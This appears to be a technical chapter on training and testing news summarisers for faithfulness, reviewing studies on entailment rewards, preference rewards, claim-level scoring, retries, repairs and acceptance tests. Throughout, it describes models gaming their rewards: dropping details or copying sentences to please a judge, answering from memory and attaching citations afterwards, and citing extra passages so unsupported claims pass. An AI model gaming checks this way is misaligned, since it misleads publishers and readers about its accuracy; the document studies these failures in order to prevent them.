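With β at 0.1, training removes most of the errors. The average score is even higher with β at 0.02, but 71% of the summaries name the wrong speaker, so a publisher who checked only the score would miss the problem.

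GRPO can magnify such small differences. Its usual form divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four summaries in a group score 0.90 and the other four score 0.97, their weights are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1.

### Entailment as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier with 11 billion parameters as the judge. The classifier had learned from general examples, and P is its entailment score, the estimated probability that the summary follows from the article. The reward for a complete summary x is

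reward = (1 − α) log P − α log( π(x|c) / a(x|c) )

where a is the summariser after likelihood training. The second term is a KL penalty, and α sets its share. Dividing by 1 − α gives the familiar form with β = α/(1 − α). Because the reward is a logarithm, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each summary by a power of P:

π\*(x|c) is proportional to a(x|c) × P^((1 − α)/α)

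The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. A summary with P = 0.5 keeps 0.2% of its weight in the first case and 6% in the second, relative to a summary that the judge is sure about. The researchers tried both settings but sampled at a higher temperature when α was 0.1, which makes the output more varied, so α was not the only difference.

They trained on XSum because its reference summaries often add details that the articles lack. Reinforcement learning used only the articles. One baseline was the summariser after ordinary likelihood training, and another was trained on only the 60% of reference summaries that the classifier accepted. Three human raters then assessed each model's summaries of 100 articles.

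| Summaries by | Accepted by the classifier | Faithful (human raters) | Salient (human raters) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Likelihood training, filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
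| Journalists (references) | not reported | 23.6% | 62.6% | not reported |

The percentages from human evaluation have margins of error of about 5 points. Even so, reinforcement learning with α = 0.1 doubled the share of faithful summaries, while filtering the references with the same classifier hardly helped.

The classifier was far more lenient than the raters, who were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. Its acceptance rate was 37 points above theirs before reinforcement learning and 38 points above afterwards, with α at 0.1. Because the gap barely changed, the model did not improve its score mainly by exploiting the classifier's errors. But a publisher who trusted the classifier's 94.7% acceptance rate would expect about one summary in 19 to be faulty, while the raters found fault with more than two in five.

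The summaries also became almost a fifth shorter. To see what disappeared, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the run with α at 0.2 in which the classifier's label changed between two stages of training. In 27, the later summary dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

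The raters nevertheless found the summaries more salient, meaning that they covered the main points better. Some of the missing details were presumably invented, so readers were better off without them. In 16 of the 60 cases, however, the model had changed the main claim. The first version of one summary reported an official as saying after a mosque attack that Boko Haram was no longer a threat. A later version reported him as denying that the group was behind the attack, and the classifier accepted it.

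Most of the remaining errors were extrinsic. The raters rejected, by majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the model with α at 0.1. In 28 of these, the main fault was a small addition, typically a name, number, place or role, and only five contradicted the article. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier passed most of these additions. The researchers suggest that it may have relied on facts from its own training instead of the article. A name or number check could catch some of these additions, so it is worth running alongside an entailment judge.

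### Why support alone is too easy

An entailment reward measures whether the source supports a statement, not whether readers need to know it. A summariser can therefore earn the highest possible reward by copying the first sentence of the Elm Street item or by writing "Paul Okafor owns a shop", since the item entails both.

Each additional claim also makes a summary less likely to pass, so the safest way to raise the reward is to write less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, a summary with one claim passes 95% of the time and a summary with five claims passes 77% of the time.

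In the reward used by Roit and colleagues, only the KL penalty discourages this, and it has to be large enough. Suppose the original model copies the item's first sentence once in 1,000 summaries, and all its other summaries have P = 0.4. A model that always copied the sentence would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats times α. With α at 0.1, it would score −0.69, higher than the original model's −0.82. With α at 0.2, it would score −1.38, lower than the original model's −0.73.

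Model size also affected summary length in the experiments. With α at 0.2, summaries from models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed close to their original length. A model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, which scored well with the classifier but left out much of the news.

### Human preferences as the reward

People can weigh relevance and style as well as support. In an experiment at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used human choices to train GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. A reward model learned to give each summary a score r such that the probability of picking summary i was

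exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

with the sum running over the four summaries. Reinforcement learning then raised this score, with a KL penalty. GopherCite later used a reward model of the same general kind. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

The trained models mostly copied from the source. The table shows how often they copied whole sentences, and how many of 30 summaries contained only statements that the source supported. The researchers judged the accuracy themselves.

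| Training | Reddit: copied sentences | Reddit: accurate | News: copied sentences | News: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2's own | | 6 of 30 | | 6 of 30 |
| References only | | 8 of 30 | | 19 of 30 |
| References, then human preferences | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| Human preferences only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

Even with samples of only 30, the gap between the last two rows is too large to be chance. The models that had first learned from references rephrased more, and often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed the meaning. These are intrinsic errors, like the one in sentence D.

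The instructions help explain the copying, because labellers had to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and the copied text was accurate, so training reinforced the copying. Ziegler and colleagues write that the model "degenerated to copying", but at least did not make false statements.

They also suspected that some labellers used copying as a shortcut, because spotting a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase. This would explain the odd result that labellers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Labellers may have been rewarding text that was easy to verify, in which case the reward model also learned to favour copied text.

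The models copied selectively. Their summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 without training on human choices also avoided copying such openings, so the models may not have learned this from those choices.

### Is copying a solution?

For a publisher who cares only about faithfulness, 29 accurate summaries out of 30 is a good result. Copying a whole sentence also keeps a remark together with its speaker, so sentence D cannot arise if the model copies the sentence in which Ruiz speaks. A copied sentence can still cause an error if it depends on its neighbours, for instance if it begins with "she said" and the summary last mentioned someone else.

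But a publisher doesn't need reinforcement learning to produce summaries by copying. Ziegler and colleagues compared their models with a program that copies the first three sentences, and labellers preferred the program's output on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. If the aim was a system that rephrases, the training didn't teach the models the difficult part of the task.

How much faithfulness does rephrasing cost? Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured this by making the same trained models rephrase to different degrees. During beam search, they multiplied the probability of a summary by a penalty for every stretch of words it shared with the source:

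penalty = 2^(−L²/h²)

where L is the length of the stretch and h is a setting. With h at 4, a copied stretch of four words halves the probability and one of eight words divides it by 16. The penalty therefore hits long copied passages hardest. Using its inverse as a bonus encourages copying instead.

The researchers measured rephrasing with a score that is near 0% for copied text and near 100% when the summary shares almost no wording with the source. Human annotators then checked one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. The table gives results for two models based on BART, one trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and the other on Multi-News, whose summaries each cover several articles.

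| Decoding | CNN/*Daily Mail*: rephrasing | CNN/*Daily Mail*: faithful | Multi-News: rephrasing | Multi-News: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Ordinary | 17.6% | 91.2% | 37.0% | 73.5% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 53.5% |

Faithfulness fell at every step on both datasets. In one example, the article reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo had made its debut in a five-minute live stream on a Wednesday. Two summaries that stayed closer to the article reported this correctly, but the most heavily rephrased one said that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

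Dreyer and colleagues also propose a combined score that counts faithfulness twice and rephrasing once. The CNN and *Daily Mail* model scores highest under the strong penalty for copying, at 74.7, compared with 66.5 when it receives a bonus for copying. Its combined score is higher under the penalty even though its faithfulness is 76.7%, down from 94.8% with the bonus. A publisher with a strict rule should therefore look at faithfulness and rephrasing separately.

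Rephrasing reduces faithfulness more in some systems than in others. At a rephrasing level of 50%, the trend lines put faithfulness at 84.4% for the CNN and *Daily Mail* model and 68.9% for the Multi-News model. Entailment rewards can also improve faithfulness without much more copying. In the experiments by Roit and colleagues, the share of faithful summaries doubled while a measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. Training reduced the detail in the summaries more than it reduced the rephrasing.

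Copying is therefore a reasonable fallback for passages where the wording matters, and it is required inside quotation marks. Elsewhere, a reward for support should be combined with a second reward for including useful information in the summary.

### Paying for a correct answer only if it is faithful

Later work has mostly moved from summaries to question answering, where the second reward is easy to define because the answer is right or wrong. Rewarding the answer alone can lead a model to make more unsupported claims. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, list claims with citations and then answer a question. After supervised training, its accuracy was 69.6%, and 16.5% of its claims had no citation or did not follow from the passage they cited. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy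 to 74.6%, but the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled, to 31.8%.

To test how much the models relied on their sources, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The model trained only on correct answers lost just 5 points of accuracy, because it had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. This is dangerous because a system can, for example, recommend the right heart drug but claim that it reduced events by 38% when the cited trial found 14%.

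Their remedy is a gate, which they combine with smaller rewards:

reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A classifier estimates the probability that each claim follows from a passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and "support" is the average of the scores. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and "support" is −0.5. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalize the number of searches.

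Suppose the answer is right and the three claims score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80. The first two terms of the reward add up to 1.45. If the third claim scores 0.60 instead, they add up to −0.25. The model can't make up for one unsupported claim with two supported ones, as it could if the reward averaged the scores.

With the full reward, accuracy was 75.1% and only 4.7% of claims were unsupported. Removing the gate but keeping the reward for support raised the unsupported share to 12.8%. With the full reward, the claims also covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, scoring 82.6 compared with 65.1 after supervised training. Replacing the retrieved passages now lowered accuracy by 17 points, which suggests that the model was using them.

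GPT-5.5, a different model from the classifier that supplied the reward, judged these results. Two physicians checked 300 of the verdicts and agreed with 91.3% of them. The measure counts intrinsic and extrinsic errors together, and it also counts a supported claim as an error if the citation is missing.

The classifier used in training caught only 84.2% of unsupported claims in a test on 200 pairs of claims and passages. It also gives each claim the best score among the passages it cites, so citing more passages makes an unsupported claim more likely to pass. If such a claim has a 5% chance of passing with one citation, it has a 23% chance with five, assuming that the classifier's mistakes are independent. Chen and colleagues penalise searches partly to discourage this. A summariser works from one fixed document, so it can't collect extra sources, but it could still cite many sentences for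 one claim.

### Separating contradictions from additions

A single probability of support gives low scores to both contradictions and additions. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, use a classifier that also estimates the probability of a contradiction:

grounding = P(supported) − P(contradicted)

The program compares the model's reasoning with each section of the evidence and keeps the score furthest from zero. It rescales this score to between 0 and 1, doubles it, then adds at most 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for valid formatting.

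A correct, well-formatted answer therefore earns 4 points in total if the evidence fully supports its reasoning, 3 if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, and 2 if the evidence contradicts it. On the Elm Street item, this reward would penalise the intrinsic error in sentence A twice as much as the extrinsic error in sentence B. A publisher who forbids both kinds of error could make the penalties equal.

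Keeping only the strongest result can hide a contradiction. If one section supports the reasoning with a score of 0.95 and another contradicts it with −0.90, the program records 0.95 and discards the −0.90. A summary that gets the vote right but the speaker wrong could therefore pass, so it is safer to score each claim separately and keep the worst result.

The researchers tested the method on heart diagnoses for 1,000 intensive-care cases and on questions from the US bar exam. In the medical test, training the smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, raised the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. On the bar exam, the share of a larger Llama model's correct answers that had support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Other models improved less. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of correct and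 supported diagnoses rose from 31.0% to 38.0%.

A language model judged whether the diagnoses were correct, but the classifier that had supplied the reward also judged whether they were supported. When an independent classifier judged support instead, the gains in correct and supported diagnoses were only 1 to 16 points across five models. Tamo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the second classifier's lack of biomedical training. The models may also have partly learned to exploit the first classifier, and the results do not show which explanation is right.

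Rewarding only correct answers and format reduced support in *MedAgent-R1*, but not here. With that reward, the smallest Llama model's average grounding score rose from 45.3 to 56.4, and adding the reward for grounding raised it to 77.0. One possible reason is that a diagnosis depends on the patient's own records, so guessing from memory works less well than on an exam question. A summariser similarly depends on its source.

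### Scoring individual claims

GRPO gives every token in a text the same weight, so when a summary that misattributes Ruiz's remark gets an above-average reward, training makes the misattribution more probable too. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having GPT-4o split a model's reasoning into single claims and mark which tokens express each one. A classifier then estimates the probability h that the evidence supports the claim, and the program converts h to r = 2h − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1.

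Let A be the weight that GRPO gives to the whole text. The tokens of a claim receive the weight

(1 − w) A + w r |A|

where w reflects how far to trust the classifier's verdict. Suppose that A is 1 and the classifier gives a misattributed remark an r of −0.9. If w is 0.9, the remark's tokens receive −0.71, so training makes them less probable while it makes the rest of the summary more probable.

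The program sets w by removing the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and running the classifier again. A large change in the score suggests that the verdict depended on relevant evidence, so w is high. In a pilot study with human labels, verdicts whose scores changed more were more often right for all three classifiers tested.

This test may work against a publisher who wants to prevent additions. No sentence in the Elm Street item concerns the age of the bridge, so removing any of them would barely change the score for "built in 1931". With the published settings, w would then be about 0.31. If A is 1 and r is −0.9, the invented date receives a weight of +0.41, and training still makes it more probable. The same could happen to a contradiction if the classifier gives it a low score both with and without the relevant sentence. A publisher could avoid this by reducing trust only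 when the classifier judges a claim supported.

Across four tests of hallucination, with GPT-4o as the judge, *FARCA* scored higher on average than FaithRL, an earlier method that scores each step of reasoning. The difference was 1.75 points with one small model and 2.21 points with another. The tests mostly measure whether answers are true in the world, so Xie and colleagues do not show whether the method reduces intrinsic or extrinsic errors in summaries.

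Claim-level rewards can also penalise omissions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, give each question a checklist of facts that the original model could state and that Wikipedia supported. A program marks every item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward combines three parts:

- recall, the share of the whole checklist that the answer states correctly;
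- precision, the share of correct items among those that the answer states correctly or contradicts;
- truthfulness, the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in the answer.

A checklist for the Elm Street item could have four points: the closure, the 7–2 margin, Ruiz's call for urgency and Okafor's fear of losing customers. The item's first sentence covers two of them and contradicts none, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision 1. With the researchers' weights (a quarter each for recall and precision, half for truthfulness), it earns 0.875 if its claims are judged true. A summary that also reports both speakers correctly earns 1, so the first sentence alone no longer earns the maximum.

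The table gives results without such a checklist for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a set of questions that require long factual answers. Automatic evaluators compared the claims in the answers with external sources.

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Combined | 0.681 | 0.552 |

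Training for truthfulness alone produced the most accurate claims but cut recall almost in half, because leaving facts out was easier than getting them right. The entailment experiments had produced shorter summaries for the same reason. The combined reward kept the recall but gave up much of the gain in precision.

These figures measure truth in the world, because the questions come without a source document. The label "contradicted" resembles an intrinsic error, but the method of Li and colleagues has no category for additions that are true but unsupported. Training a summariser this way would require a checklist drawn from the source document and a judge of support in place of the truthfulness model. A true date for the bridge would then lower the reward if the judge noticed that it was missing from the item.

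## Checking finished text and deciding whether the system passes

A trained model with a mask can still break the rule, for instance by reaching the length limit in the middle of a quotation. The publisher therefore runs the checker on every finished summary. If the checker returns 0, the system can generate another summary, repair the faulty one or withhold it. The check must cover the exact text that readers will see, so the publisher must rerun it after any edit.

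### Trying again

If 25% of summaries fail the check and each attempt is independent, the probability that four attempts all fail is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Retrying only works if the system samples, because greedy decoding would normally return the same faulty summary each time.

But some documents are harder than others. Suppose that attempts never fail for half of the documents and fail 50% of the time for the other half. The average failure rate is still 25%, but all four attempts now fail for 3.1% of documents (0.5 × 0.5⁴), eight times as many as before. If every attempt fails for a quarter of the documents and none fails for the rest, further attempts do not help.

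| Attempts | Every document fails 25% of the time | Half never fail, half fail 50% of the time | A quarter always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 25% |

If each document has its own failure rate f, the share of documents for which all k attempts fail is the average of fᵏ across documents. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for problems of varying difficulty. If f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), which is 20% after four attempts and 1% after 99.

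Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, because a few very hard problems came to dominate it.

Recent systems also fail unevenly. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the model listed as Opus succeeded on every attempt at six tasks and failed every attempt at eight others. Two attempts at the same task both succeeded 32.7% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, that would imply a 57% success rate per attempt and a 1% chance of eight successes in a row, but the model achieved eight successes on 24% of the tasks.

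A publisher can estimate the benefit of more attempts by summarising each test document eight times. If six of the eight summaries fail, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four summaries contain only failures, so four attempts would all fail about 21% of the time. The average of this figure over all the test documents is the share of documents that the system would have to repair or withhold.

### Withholding the summary

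The system can guarantee the rule only by publishing nothing when the last attempt fails, much as GopherCite declines to answer when its score is too low. This reduces coverage, the share of requests that receive a summary. In the example with hard and easy documents, a limit of four attempts would leave 3.1% of requests without a summary.

Summaries of articles with many quotations or unusual punctuation are more likely to fail the check, so the missing summaries are not a random sample. A publisher could lose the summaries for most of its court reports and hardly any of its weather stories. The publisher can send the affected articles to an editor, or use an article's first sentence as the summary if that sentence passes the check.

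*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that the researchers applied to their own work. A program blocked publication of their evaluation criteria until every claim about a number had a supporting word-for-word quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, one because it contradicted its source and four because they were broader than the evidence. The rule added time, but the researchers corrected all five claims and dropped none.

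### Repairing the summary

A repair can make a summary pass the check without making it accurate. Sentence E attributes an invented remark about steel to Ruiz, which is an extrinsic error. A program that replaced the remark with a real quotation from the item could produce "Ruiz said 'We will lose half our customers.'" The summary would then pass the quotation check but contain an intrinsic error, because Okafor said this. Deleting the quotation marks from sentence C would also make it pass the check, but would leave "survive" in place.

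The correction system by Chen and colleagues replaces unsupported names and numbers in a summary with others from the article. A classifier then chooses between the original summary and the altered versions. The researchers trained the classifier on reference summaries whose names all occurred in the article, using versions with swapped names as negative examples.

The system changed 13.3% of BART's summaries of BBC articles. In the sample that human annotators judged, it removed most extrinsic errors but raised the share of summaries with intrinsic errors from 1.7% to 29.1%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. For every 100 summaries that lost an extrinsic error, roughly 57 became faithful and 44 gained an intrinsic error (the figures are rounded).

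Some repairs worked well, such as replacing the wrong name of a footballer on loan to Tranmere Rovers with the right one. Others could not work because the article contained no correct replacement. One faulty summary called the broadcaster Andrew Marr "one of the most important scientific discoveries in human life". The system replaced his name with another person's, but the sentence needed something other than a person.

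Deletion avoids this problem but removes more text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three kinds of repair on 916 texts that a detector had flagged, including 204 summaries. A language model checked each claim against the source. Depending on the kind of repair, the program then deleted the rejected claims, replaced them with text from the source where possible, or tried to rewrite them first. The table shows how many texts still contained unsupported content according to Llama-3.1-70B, one of three judges.

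| Repair | Claims kept | Texts with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace, otherwise delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, otherwise replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the methods in this order, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge. Deletion reduced the share of faulty texts by 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge and by only 4 with Gemma.

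Some replacements were accurate but didn't fit where the program put them. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the classy atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The repair also damaged correct text. Of the claims that the checking model rejected and the researchers could match to human annotations, 60% were ones the annotators had not marked as errors. The program also edited 83.5% of the texts that the detector had flagged by mistake.

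Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but correcting their answers can still introduce new ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered medical questions and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. After 1,920 runs, the final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the checking model still rejected, and correction had introduced 17 of them (35%). The checking model had rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors.

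The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors that the checking model still rejected at the end. From a doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims, they estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a range from 95 to 963.

One way to limit the damage is to change as few words as possible. In *Detect, Remask, Repair*, Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) score each token of a summary, blank out the most suspicious ones and have a model fill the gaps, leaving the other tokens fixed. Their system can also skip summaries that look faithful. The method suits summaries that need updating as news comes in. But on synthetic news timelines, writing a new summary scored higher on faithfulness than repairing the old one, so a publisher with no draft to preserve should try that first.

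A cautious program would restore a quotation's original wording only when the faulty version closely matches a remark by the same speaker. It would change "survive" back to "wait" in sentence C and delete sentence E. Every repaired summary must then go through all the checks again.

### Choosing among several summaries

Several summaries of the same document may pass the quotation check, and some will be more faithful than others. Maynez and colleagues tested whether an entailment score could identify the most faithful one. For each of the 500 articles in their annotation study, they compared summaries from four systems and chose the one that a classifier rated most likely to be entailed by the article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system.

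ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 38.42 to 35.93, partly because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S. After further training on the human labels, the classifier chose faithful summaries 31.7% of the time, and ROUGE-1 rose back to 37.31.

Selection can help only if at least one candidate is faithful. If the four systems had made their errors independently, at least one of their summaries would have been faithful for 66% of the articles. The true share was probably lower, because some articles are difficult for every system, but the classifier may still have missed many faithful summaries.

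In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer scores and 16 candidate summaries from a single model. For BBC articles, they used one automatic score, FENICE, to choose the candidate that agreed best with the article, and another, FIZZ, to evaluate the chosen summaries.

| Candidates from | FIZZ before | FIZZ after | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
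|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.05 | 33.23 | 41.78 | 37.96 |
| Sampling | 16.91 | 28.84 | 38.27 | 38.67 |

Selection lowered ROUGE only for beam search, probably because beam search's original choice was already the model's most probable summary. Selection had more room to improve the sampled summaries, though their final FIZZ score was still lower than with beam search.

Their full method also measures consensus by comparing each candidate with 64 other summaries from the same model. If nearly all of them report that the council voted to close the bridge, sentence A gets a low score. But if most of them attribute Ruiz's remark to Okafor, consensus favours the error. In a human evaluation on 50 articles, the best version scored 4.87 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 4.79 for ordinary decoding, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence of an improvement.

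A publisher should apply the quotation check first and rank only the summaries that pass. Otherwise, a summary with one altered quotation could rank first because of its high entailment score.

### What an acceptance test has to measure

Before release, the publisher has to decide whether the whole system, including its retries and repairs, is good enough. The publisher needs to test it on documents unlike the training data, such as articles from other outlets, transcripts and texts with nested quotations. Settings that work on one collection may not suit another. Soetedjo and colleagues got the best results from FENICE with a 75% weight on consensus for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but a 25% weight for BBC articles.

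If the system withholds every summary that fails the quotation check, running the same checker on its published output will always show a violation rate of zero. People therefore have to compare the published quotations with the source to find any errors the checker missed, for example because it did not recognise an unusual quotation mark. The checker's results on first drafts are still worth recording, because they show how much the system depends on retries.

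An evaluation should report the violation rate both per quotation and per summary. If each quotation has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 5.9% of summaries with three quotations will contain at least one error. The rate per summary can also be low when the rate per quotation is high, if most summaries contain no quotations.

For the same reason, the test has to count quotations. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, 66.2% of gpt-4.1-mini's quotations were genuine, but the model attached no quotation to about half of its claims. Of all its claims, 36.3% had a genuine quotation and 13.2% were fully supported by one. Using all claims as the denominator at every stage prevents a model from improving its score by quoting less. For a summariser, editors can write summaries of the same articles to show how many quotations to expect.

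Reviewers then check whether the named person made each remark and whether the summary preserves its meaning, since the quotation checker can test neither. They should not see the system's own scores. To find more errors with the same effort, a publisher can have a second model judge the summaries and send every disputed case to the reviewers. Masimov and colleagues drew their 100 claims for the doctor's review from 300 that the first model had accepted. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that the second model disputed, and in 2 of 89 others. Disputed claims made up only 11 of the 300, so the estimate has to weight the two groups accordingly:

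(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

Simply dividing 5 errors by 100 claims would give 5%.

Intrinsic and extrinsic errors should be reported separately because they call for different repairs. For the same reason, failed quotations in first drafts should be divided into paraphrases and fabrications. *VetScore* found that Mistral Small 4 had paraphrased about 23% of the excerpts it presented as exact and fabricated all or part of more than 14%. A program can often restore the original wording of a paraphrase, but an invented remark must be removed. The test results should also include the share of requests for which the system withheld its output, because a system that withholds almost everything can have very low error rates.

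### How many quotations to check

Finding no errors in a sample puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n independent quotations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so 300 quotations without an error support a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 quotations without an error.

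One error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all 1,065 quotations from claude-opus-5 and all 682 from gemini-3.8-flash were correct. By this calculation, those results support error rates below 0.28% and 0.44%, respectively.

These limits assume that the quotations are independent, but quotations from the same article may not be. If the program mishandles a nested quotation, it may get every remark in that article wrong. In the worst case, 300 quotations from 100 articles count as only 100 observations, and the upper limit is 3%. Checking one quotation per article is safer. The limit also applies only to articles like those in the test.

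### A scorecard for a misleading system

All the numbers in this example are invented. A publisher tests its summariser on 500 recent articles that contain quotations. The system makes up to four attempts at each and withholds the summary if they all fail. No summary contains more than one quotation.

Of the 500 first drafts, 360 contain a quotation, and 60 of those fail the check (17% of the drafts with quotations and 12% of all drafts). Retrying produces a passing summary for 40 of the 60 articles, always by leaving out the quotation. The system withholds the summaries of the other 20. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of failing, it would probably have withheld none.

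Reviewers then read the 480 published summaries, 300 of which contain a quotation. The publisher set the limits before the test.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests withheld | 20 of 500 (4%) | at most 5% | pass |
| Quotations with wrong wording | 0 of 300 | below 1% at 95% confidence | pass |
| Summaries with a misworded quotation | 0 of 480 | below 1% at 95% confidence | pass |
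| Summaries with a quotation | 300 of 480 (63%) | at least 75% (editors: 80%) | **fail** |
| Quotations with the wrong speaker | 18 of 300 (6%) | at most 1% | **fail** |
| Quotations with the right speaker but a misleading context | 24 of 300 (8%) | at most 2% | **fail** |
| Summaries with an intrinsic error | 72 of 480 (15%) | at most 3% | **fail** |
| Summaries with an extrinsic error | 24 of 480 (5%) | at most 3% | **fail** |

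Only 390 of the 500 requests (78%) produced a faithful summary, although the publisher could truthfully advertise that 96% received a summary and that reviewers found no misworded quotations. Of the 300 quotations, 42 (14%) mislead the reader about who said something or what they meant. They account for 42 of the 72 summaries with an intrinsic error. The other 30 have errors outside the quotation marks, such as a reversed vote. Six of the 72 also contain an extrinsic error, and another 18 summaries contain only extrinsic errors, so 90 are faulty.

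The publisher should not release this system. Software that inserts the speaker's name along with the stored quotation could prevent most of the 18 misattributions, and allowing only complete remarks could prevent some of the 24 misleading contexts. Neither change would correct a reversed vote. The next test needs 500 new articles because the publisher has used the first set to decide what to fix.
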